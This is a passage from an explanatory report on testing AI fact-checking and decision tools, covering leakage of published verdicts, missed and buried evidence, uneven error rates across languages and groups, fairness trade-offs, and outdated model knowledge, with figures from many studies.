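Some of the gain from web search probably also came from finding published verdicts. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports the same problem on AVeriTeC, where GPT-4o with web search often found the fact-checks behind the reference labels and was right on 74.6% of claims. The paper's own system ignores anything published after the claim and scored 76.4% with a much smaller model. A tool can therefore do well on real claims without finding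 the published verdict, although the model may have learned some outcomes in training.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) estimates how much evidence published after a claim helps a model check it. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from the evidence for AVeriTeC claims and tested a model on two versions of what was left. The model was right on 78.2% of claims with only the pages they could date to before the claim, and on 84.4% with all the pages. They attribute 3.1 points, about half of the difference, to hindsight. Much of the rest probably arose because the first version was smaller, since it left out many pages without a usable date. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, later evidence made almost no difference, but the dataset contained little of it.

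Hindsight alone therefore has a fairly small effect once fact-checks are removed from the evidence. Copying a published ruling can have a much larger effect, as the PolitiFact summaries show. A buyer can measure how much a tool depends on such rulings by running the same test twice, the second time with fact-checking sites blocked. If accuracy falls sharply, the tool may still be good at recognising old rumours, but nobody should rely on it for new claims.

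### Verdicts that leave something out

A verdict can rest entirely on genuine, accurately quoted sources and still be wrong because the tool missed contrary evidence. If Brackwell's packet contained the recall notice and the newspaper article but not the regulator's report, the salmonella story would look plausible. A user who opened both sources would find nothing wrong with either, and would need to run a new search to find the report.

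Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how many necessary facts are missing when models use search to answer medical questions. The researchers divided expert answers to 200 questions into 1,924 facts that an adequate answer needed, and 18 medical experts looked for each fact in the retrieved passages and the models' replies. The top 16 passages covered 40.7% of the facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 was relevant. One search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a model used them in its reply.

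More of the necessary facts were lost at the next step, because the models often failed to use relevant passages. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the necessary facts, and those Llama-3.1-8B cited covered 22.1%. A failed search could also make a model leave out facts it would have included without searching. When the retrieved passages lacked a necessary fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same facts without any search.

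Kim and colleagues then tried a separate fix for each fault. To find more of the evidence, they had a model write out its reasoning about the question, which the tool used to write a better query. To keep out irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on the experts' judgements. Both fixes helped, and together they improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on medical exam questions. But the two strongest models still did no better than they had without search.

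The first repair can fail when the model's first guess is wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks. The model first guessed parvovirus, so the new query searched for parvovirus and didn't retrieve the evidence for the right diagnosis. A tool that searches based on its first guess can easily collect support for that guess. Developers could have the tool also search for evidence against its provisional verdict, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

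Average results may also improve without reducing the most dangerous omissions. In 40 skin cases that dermatologists reviewed, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them, whether it had no search, an ordinary search or the improved search.

Even a tool designed to split claims into parts can leave some parts unchecked. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the model sometimes left a claim with several parts whole and marked it as supported when the evidence covered only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if the tool finds evidence for each part separately and judges each part reliably. Otherwise, a mistake about one part carries over into the final verdict. For example, a tool might split the Brackwell claim correctly and then use the recall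 notice as evidence for all three statements, including the cause.

A user can catch some of these gaps without access to the tool's logs. They can list the statements in the claim, including any cause introduced by "because", and check that the results page gives each one its own finding and a source that addresses it. If a statement has no finding, the tool has not verified it, whatever the overall label.

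### Evidence buried in a large file

Even when the tool has the right document, it may have trouble finding the decisive sentence. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models and found that all of them became less accurate as the text grew longer and made least use of evidence near the middle. One of them, Jev, can only choose from a fixed set of answers, as a judge does when it picks a label. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the necessary sentence was in the middle. Niwa and colleagues also found that models verified claims less accurately when they had to locate the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

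According to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), accuracy drops sharply when a small share of the documents are misleading, then levels off as that share grows. In one example with 100 unneeded documents, making 10% of them misleading cut the weight the model gave to the correct document by 76%. Filtering usually recovered little accuracy, because a few misleading documents were enough to cause most of the loss. The filter in Kim and colleagues' study did help, perhaps because many of the passages it removed were off-topic rather than misleading.

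In these experiments the model received the text directly. An analyst who gives a tool a folder of several hundred files also needs it to decide which ones to open. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested this in September 2026 with a data room, a folder of documents that investors examine before a deal. All the documents were invented, so the source of every fact was known. Six flagship models, each from a different developer, answered 41 questions about finance and insurance, using software tools to search and read the files. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition and all the documents in the "buried" condition. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition.

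Each question required two to five linked look-ups. For example, to decide whether a fund may buy more of a security, an analyst has to find the version of the fund's investment rules in force on the day, the clause that limits the size of a holding, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. These documents don't refer to each other.

| Model | Clean, all questions | Buried, all questions | Buried, two look-ups | Buried, five look-ups |
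|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | 100% | 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | 95.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | 91.7% | 38.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 100% | 47.6% |

Every model scored lower with the full folder, by 4 to 18 points, and used its tools 1.6 to 3.2 times as often. Questions with two look-ups caused little trouble in either condition. Those with five were hard even in the clean folder, where accuracy ranged from 55% to 86%. On these, GPT-5.6-sol scored the same in both conditions, and Fable 5 did slightly better with the full folder. Much of the difficulty of a long chain therefore seems to lie in combining the documents, which a better search would not fix. But only seven questions had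 five look-ups, so one question could shift these figures considerably. Sánchez also assigned the number of look-ups when designing the questions and did not prove that fewer would not be enough.

Some of the lost accuracy may have come from a limit on searching. Fable 5 used up its search allowance on 55% of the buried questions and then had to answer with what it had. It was right on 72% of those, compared with 87% of the questions it answered without reaching the limit. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 44% and 88%. A larger allowance might help, but the questions on which the models reached the limit were probably harder to begin with.

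The program that graded the answers also had faults. It accepted an answer only if the answer contained the reference answer or a listed variant, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the reference was "$8.4 million". Allowing for a few such differences in dates, amounts and company names changed 46 results from wrong to right. Sánchez reviewed a sample of 84 answers without seeing which model had written them, and also ruled on disputed questions. Two of the 41 questions were faulty when checked against their source documents. In a third, the reference answer required a detail that the question had not asked for. Three of the models happened to include it and the other three never did, which gave the first three an unfair advantage.

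Removing the two faulty questions weakened the main result, the drop from the clean to the buried condition. The drop was statistically clear for four of the six models with all 41 questions, but only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro with the remaining 39. Almost all the gaps between models in the buried condition are also small enough to be due to chance, and Sánchez declines to rank the models.

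## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some people, languages or viewpoints

A tool that makes most of its mistakes about the same few groups can have the same overall accuracy as one that spreads its mistakes evenly. Uneven errors are one form of bias, and errors that lean in one direction are another.

Suppose a checker makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 claims, half of them true and half false. If it flags about 50 true claims as false and passes about 50 false ones, with no pattern in whom they concern, the errors look random. If 90 of the mistakes are true claims flagged as false, the checker leans towards calling claims false. If claims about Polish firms make up a tenth of the test but account for 40 of the mistakes, the errors fall more heavily on those firms. Random errors still affect individuals, but they partly cancel out when an organisation adds up many verdicts, while biased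 errors accumulate.

### How bias gets in

A common cause of uneven errors is a training label that is a poor proxy for what the system is meant to predict. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a well-known case, a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the program ranked them as healthier than they were. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

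An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this bias. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with patients' health. A fraud screen can have the same fault if its developers count every claim an investigator refused as fraudulent.

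Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. The original findings came from one program at one academic medical centre, so they may not hold elsewhere. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* returned to the problem with a method for comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels. It reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to find the least biased label.

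Having little data about a group is another cause of uneven errors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict a stroke. These have little to do with strokes but are more common in the records of people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do. Similarly, a fact-checker has less evidence to find when few newspapers, archives or earlier fact-checks exist in a language or about a country.

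A model may also favour certain answers regardless of the evidence. *When Scale Meets Diversity*, which tested claim-checking in 25 languages, found that large models strongly favoured the most frequent labels when the data were unbalanced. ChatGPT tends to answer "true".

### Splitting the results by language

To look for uneven errors, a tester sorts the test cases by group and calculates each group's error rates. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fair Fact-Checking*, testing eight open models on the same 1,500 statements, half true and half false, in eight languages. The models had to answer from memory. The average AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages.

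The gap was widest for the two smallest models. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, while Qwen-32B did almost equally well in all eight languages. But the larger DeepSeek-67B also did much worse in Arabic, scoring 0.642 compared with 0.875 in English. A newsroom that works in Arabic needs the Arabic score because the model's published average for languages other than English, 0.861, doesn't reflect this drop. That figure matches the average of the six languages without Arabic, and including Arabic lowers the average to 0.830.

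The models contained some of the knowledge that their answers lacked. Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3B's internal activity, and it separated true from false Arabic statements with an AUROC of 0.871. Adjusting that activity to resemble the pattern for English raised the model's own score to 0.841.

Testing the same statements in every language removes differences in difficulty if the translations are good. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) warns that translation errors and details of the scoring can distort such comparisons. In its first results, GPT-5 appeared to do 17.6% worse in French than in English, a surprisingly large gap for a language with so much training data. A fluent speaker should therefore read a sample of the test claims before evaluators attribute a gap to the model. Ahmad and colleagues used existing translations without reviewing them. They also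 describe their statements as a mix of news claims and encyclopedic facts, but their appendix lists a collection of encyclopedic facts as the only source.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested nine models on 5,000 real claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models, all now old, had no web search. When they gave a definite verdict, they were less accurate in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3%. The differences between regions were larger. Five of the models were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North, and most of the larger models gave definite verdicts 22% to 28% less often. Counting only wrong verdicts would therefore miss that some users more often get no answer. However, the claims differed between languages and regions, so some may have been harder.

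The number of claims per language also matters. Qazi and colleagues had 1,769 claims in English, 734 in Portuguese, 525 in Spanish and 399 in Hindi. That leaves 1,573 for the other 43 languages, or about 37 each. If a tool has an error rate of *p* in a group of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 399 claims and 13 points with 37. When comparing languages, the researchers sensibly used only the four largest groups. A vendor that reports results for 47 languages should give the number of cases in each.

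Giving a model good evidence doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models the text of published fact-checks with the verdicts removed, for 190 claims in each of four languages. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 80% of claims in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised its accuracy on them to 51%. No claim was labelled "supported" and most were false, so these figures largely measure how readily the model answers "refuted" in each language. Shah also says the accuracy figures cover only false claims, but the percentages fit a total of 190, so it is unclear which claims were scored. The results show a large difference in behaviour between languages, but measuring accuracy would require a test that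 also includes true claims.

### Face matching and AI-text detection

British police use face-matching software to compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software on 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set a minimum score for returning a match. A search produces a false match if it returns anyone when the person in the picture is not in the database.

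| Group (number of volunteers) | False matches, cutoff 0.8 | Correct person found, cutoff 0.8 | Correct person found, cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women (60) | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men (51) | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women (53) | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men (45) | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women (82) | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men (86) | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

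At a cutoff of 0.8, the overall rate of false matches was 2.7%. The rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but a tester can see the full problem for Black women only by splitting the results by ethnicity and sex together. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software then found the correct person less often, and significantly less often for Black people than for White people.

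The test included 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but these came from only 401 volunteers, and pictures of the same person tend to produce similar errors. The laboratory's standard error for Black women is 2.6 points, so their true error rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for White people.

A false match puts people in the database at risk of becoming suspects. Which people are falsely matched also depends on whose pictures the police search for. In a calculation with a looser cutoff of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when all six groups appeared equally often in the searches, but 9% when the mix of groups followed arrest figures.

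The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It argues that trained staff check every match, and says the Home Office has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had pressed to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (November 2026) reports an inspection that found some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

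Software meant to detect AI-written text has also made more errors on some groups of writers than on others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which detectors labelled more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

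Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, used five public AI-text detectors trained on English to check Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged 81.4% of the passages as machine-written. Another, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of the passages, but 87.6% when they were cut to 50 words. If 5% of the texts a school received were machine-written, 93% of the texts Fakespot flagged would be the work of honest writers. Ozaman checked the quality of 52 passages and found only 33 sound; most of the others were cut off or read like translations. The first detector still flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

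The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably on average than native speakers, and Ozaman reports that the study found no systematic bias against them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) adds that some of the difference between groups may come from writing conditions, such as a strictly regulated format, rather than from who the writers are.

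### Changing one attribute at a time

A swap test can show what caused a gap in error rates between two groups. The tester takes a case, changes only the description of the person, and compares the tool's answers. Comparing the groups' error rates cannot show the cause when the groups differ in many ways.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, a test that *AI health literacy* also discusses. They presented each case with 32 different descriptions of the patient and kept the medical details the same. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended only basic tests or none for patients described as having lower incomes.

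*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a test of three Chinese models. Qwen gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication and more often recommended transferring uninsured patients. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected the models' answers more than education did. The three models had different biases on the same task, so a hospital cannot assume that one model's results apply to another. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied combinations of sex and race in emergency triage, where staff decide who needs treatment first. The language models handled missing or unfamiliar data better than older statistical models did, but they also showed bias.

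The same method works on text. In the early test of AI-text detectors, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the non-native speakers' vocabulary sound more native, and the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays. Simplifying the American pupils' vocabulary led the detectors to flag more of theirs. This is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to word choice, although ChatGPT had edited the non-native speakers' essays that they now accepted as human.

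A hospital could run its own test on 200 past cases by submitting two versions of each, one with a richer patient and one with a poorer patient. Suppose the recommendation differs between versions in 15 cases, favouring the richer patient in 12 and the poorer patient in three. If the differences were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. An even split would suggest that the tool is merely unstable, which the hospital can check by also submitting some cases twice unaltered.

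Some differences in output are justified. A patient's sex can properly affect the diagnosis of abdominal pain, so a clinician has to decide in advance which attributes should make no difference in each case. Passing a swap test is also weak evidence of fairness. A program that never receives a patient's race would pass a swap test on race even if its other data reflected unequal access to care, as happened with the program that predicted spending.

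### When measures of fairness conflict

A tool with equal error rates for two groups can still treat them unequally in another sense. Suppose a fraud screen is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group it catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The groups differ only in the share of claims that are fraudulent.

| | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 10% |
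|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Honest claims flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 50% |

An honest person in either group has the same 10% chance of being falsely flagged. But a flagged person in group B is five times as likely to be honest as one in group A, so an investigator who treats all flags alike will be wrong much more often about group B.

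The agency could try to make flags equally reliable. Rearranging the precision formula gives the necessary false-alarm rate *f* for a base rate *b*, a hit rate *s* and a precision *v*:

*f* = *s* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

If the hit rate stays the same, *f* has to fall to 1.1% for flags to be right 90% of the time in group B. An honest person in group A would then be nine times as likely to receive a false flag as one in group B. Chouldechova used this relationship in 2017 to prove that if two groups have different base rates and an imperfect tool's flags are equally reliable for both, the tool cannot have both the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate for the two groups.

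Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result, also in 2017, for tools that return a score instead of a flag. They considered three conditions. The scores are calibrated in each group, people who committed fraud have the same average score *x* in both groups, and honest people have the same average score *y* in both. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so:

*b* = *b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y*

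Rearranging this gives *b* / (1 − *b*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *b* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect tool, for which *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. An imperfect score therefore cannot meet all three conditions when the base rates differ.

Some gaps are avoidable despite these results. An agency can still equalise hit rates and false-alarm rates, as in the table, and better data can reduce errors for everyone. The proofs also don't justify a gap where the base rates are equal. Ahmad and colleagues used the same statements in each language, half of them true, so the proofs don't explain why Llama-3B did so badly in Arabic. Recorded base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have looked harder at group A for years, its records will show more fraud even if people in both groups cheat equally often.

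The choice between measures depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag stops someone's payments at once, the false-alarm rate matters most, because it is an honest person's risk of losing money. If an investigator only uses the flag to decide where to look, how often flags are correct in each group may matter more. An agency should publish both measures, along with the base rates and the number of cases in each group.

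### Who chooses the trusted sources

A fact-checking tool needs a rule for deciding which sources to trust, such as the list of approved sites that Niwa and colleagues used or a search engine's ranking. The choice of rule can determine the verdict before the judge has read anything, and people disagree about who should make that choice.

One answer is to rely on professional fact-checkers and established news outlets. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) credits bodies such as the International Fact-Checking Network with shared methods and professional standards. Critics object that such sources have political leanings, and the sources that models cited in DeVerna and colleagues' study did lean left. A lean in the sources does not prove that the verdicts are wrong. To find out, a tester would compare the error rates on claims from each political side, using reference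 labels that people from both sides accept. Counting how many claims are flagged on each side is not enough, because one side may have made more false claims in the sample.

Another answer is that each country should control its own AI, including the data and cultural outlook behind it. Asmolov, who criticises this position, reports that the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, called for national AI models in 2024 and 2025 to counter Western dominance. Supporters say such models protect against cultural uniformity and unequal power over what counts as knowledge. European policymakers have also taken up the idea, and Asmolov considers their concerns valid. The gaps between languages and regions partly support the argument, since a tool built mainly on English sources may serve other countries badly.

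But a government that chooses the sources can also shield itself from checking. Asmolov describes War on Fakes, a Russian state-backed project that endorses claims matching the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, which the head of the state news agency TASS said uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats that claim as a statement of intent, not as proof that the system works. Language models made in Russia heavily censor the topic of the war in Ukraine, and the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids subjects that are politically sensitive in China. American models have also given distorted answers to sensitive questions asked in Chinese.

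Better local coverage is easier to justify than state control, because a developer can add Romanian newspapers or Hindi archives without letting a ministry approve the list. Asmolov would go further and have AI tools present competing interpretations instead of ruling on them, while maintaining that not all claims are equally valid. This could help with a dispute over who is to blame for a war, but it would help less with a factual question such as whether the samples in the Brackwell recall contained salmonella.

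A buyer can measure how much the choice of trusted sources affects the verdicts by asking the vendor for its list and running the same claims with a different one. Where a verdict changes, someone who knows the country and its press should read the sources behind both verdicts.

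## Checking whether the verdict is out of date

Brackwell's formula was off the shelves until June, when shops began selling it again. A question like "Is Brackwell's formula off the shelves?" has no single correct answer until someone sets its reference time, the date for which the tool should judge it.

In the Japanese benchmark from Niwa and colleagues, 46% of the questions have answers that can change, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Adding the date to the prompt changed macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the six models. Llama-3.1-Swallow gained 0.063 when it had to find the answer among several web pages, but Qwen3-Swallow lost 0.029 when it received the decisive passage. Including the date in a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the tool will use it.

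The right reference date can also be in the past. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that a dispute is generally governed by the version of the law in force when the events took place, with some exceptions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Without search, the models applied rules that had since changed, and with web search they tended to use the newest version even when an older one governed the case. Accuracy improved substantially when the software identified the date of the events and gave the model only the versions valid on that date. A lawyer can check a tool for this fault by asking the same question about events before and after a known amendment.

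### Four things that age

Four parts of a tool and its testing can go out of date, at different speeds. The intervals below are rules of thumb, and a fast-changing subject needs shorter ones.

| What ages | How staleness shows | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training knowledge | With search off, the tool gives the old answer to questions whose answer changed recently | At every change of model, and every few months with new questions |
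| The indexed sources | The newest document is weeks old, or a withdrawn document appears as current | Weekly for the index, and before any important verdict for the sources it cites |
| Reference labels and thresholds | A fresh search supports the tool against the label, or the number of alerts changes although the cases have not | Before each round of testing for labels, and every three months for thresholds |
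| The population on which developers fitted a statistical model | More inputs are missing or unusual, and predicted risks no longer match outcomes | Daily for inputs, and monthly for predictions once outcomes are known |

### What the model learned in training

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated one 27% of the time.

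Developers often publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model is not necessarily reliable on everything before that date. In this test, accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear in more of the training text because other authors have had longer to cite them. A model may therefore have learned little about a guideline issued a year before the cutoff.

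Retracted papers are a harder case because the original text often stays in circulation after the journal withdraws the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 papers that had attracted wide attention, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Working offline, the models answered "not retracted" in 82% to 88% of cases. Many replies said only that the title and abstract showed no sign of a retraction, so the models had apparently not used anything they had learned about the paper. Even when they correctly reported a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

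Only about 0.1% of the usable answers about sound papers made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction. The absence of a warning from an offline tool is almost no evidence that a paper has not been retracted, so the user should check the journal's own page.

### When training and evidence disagree

Many tools give the model fresh evidence to make up for its old training, but the model may still answer from what it learned in training. In June 2026, Sun, Shang and colleagues measured how often this happens in seven models, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked each model to judge a claim several times without evidence, and counted an answer as firm if the model gave it every time.

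If a model's answer was wrong, the researchers gave it accurate evidence and recorded how often it corrected itself. If the answer was right, they gave it evidence that GPT-4o had falsified, by swapping names or contradicting the original, and recorded how often the model kept its answer. A separate test used true claims about events after every model's training cutoff, and included only claims that the models had got wrong without evidence.

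| Model | Firm wrong answers corrected | Firm right answers kept | New events accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 41% | 72% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 56% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 51% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 72% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 40% | 56% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 30% | 97% |

Accurate evidence corrected fewer than half of each model's firm errors. Errors that a model made less consistently were easier to correct, and accurate evidence corrected 67% of DeepSeek-v3's. Llama3-8B had the worst combination, with false evidence overturning 70% of its firm right answers and accurate evidence correcting only 31% of its firm wrong ones.

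The last column needs some caution because every claim about a new event was true. A model that tends to answer "true" after reading any related text would do well, which may explain part of Llama3-8B's 97%. More worryingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 rejected about three-quarters of these true claims even though they received accurate evidence about the events.

These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama3 balanced the two kinds of evidence far better than the 8-billion one. A buyer can run a small version of the test on a current tool, starting with ten recent changes, such as a new chief executive or a lower dose limit. For each change, the buyer attaches the page announcing it and checks whether the verdict agrees with that page.

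### Guidelines, precedents and standards that have been replaced

Stronger models usually recognise that guidance has changed, but they may incorporate only part of the change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. The models received the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Its other answers might, for example, leave out a new condition on who should receive a treatment.

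An incomplete answer can still be safe, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But in a separate sample of 300 answers, two clinicians found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed how many were complete.

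A precedent loses its force when a later court overrules it. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models on 236 examples from the US Supreme Court. They gave each model the full text of the later opinion and asked whether it overruled the earlier case. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 gave it only 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. When they failed, GPT-5 usually answered "false", while Gemini mostly answered "unknown", which at least lets a lawyer know that the question still needs checking. When the models had to name the overruled case themselves, GPT-5 was right on 82% of the opinions issued since 1954 and on 35% of those from before 1882.

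A tool can avoid much of this difficulty by looking up each document in a register that lists which documents have been replaced and by what. But registers have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested the effect of these gaps using 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Four models checked answers that cited the old standard, and were given the dates and summaries of both standards. With a correct register, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

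The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, so that it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but it caught one with the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not lead the models to catch the missed citations again.

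A warning that the register was incomplete worked much better. Gemini then caught 22, GPT-5.5 23, Claude 17 and Gemma only five. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported eight of 48 standards as replaced when a newer document had only updated them, a mistake it had not made with the register alone. A buyer should ask how complete the vendor's register is, when the vendor last updated it, and whether the model receives a warning about gaps.

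### Web search and breaking news

A web search can find a new guideline, but it also returns older ones. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of search tools. On questions about current guidelines, one set raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the search found the right guideline, but the model also received other pages that may have conflicted with it.

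Lu and Setiawan found that many web pages carry no usable date. A model that reads two contradictory pages without dates cannot tell which is newer. Thelwall points out that a reader may find a version of a paper archived before its retraction, or a Wikipedia article that still relies on the retracted paper. A tool that searches stored copies of pages can miss a correction in the same way.

When news breaks, there may not yet be a page that settles the claim. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, just before it published each article and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, and all of them gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. But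 Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Grok corrected a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that most people never use. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. Full Fact replied that it cannot tell which version people get in the app, so it had sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and said the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

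Google's objection has some merit for the results from the two 2.5 models. It is weaker for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made several of the errors and belonged to what Full Fact describes as Google's latest generation. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the models could find published fact-checks. A correct answer then does not show how the website would have answered while the story was breaking. The 39 errors also do not give an error rate, because there is no total number of questions to divide them by.

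The dispute matters to buyers because a product's name may not identify the model behind it. A test report should record the exact model version, the date, and whether search was on. If the vendor changes the model or the search setting, the old results may no longer apply.

### Old labels in the test set

A tool can also appear to get worse because the answers used to test it are out of date. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a system at the job site Indeed that checks AI-written statements about jobs and candidates against the original documents. After the researchers replaced its broad questions with stricter step-by-step checks, its measured accuracy on one group of about 476 examples fell from 95.6% to 82.1%.

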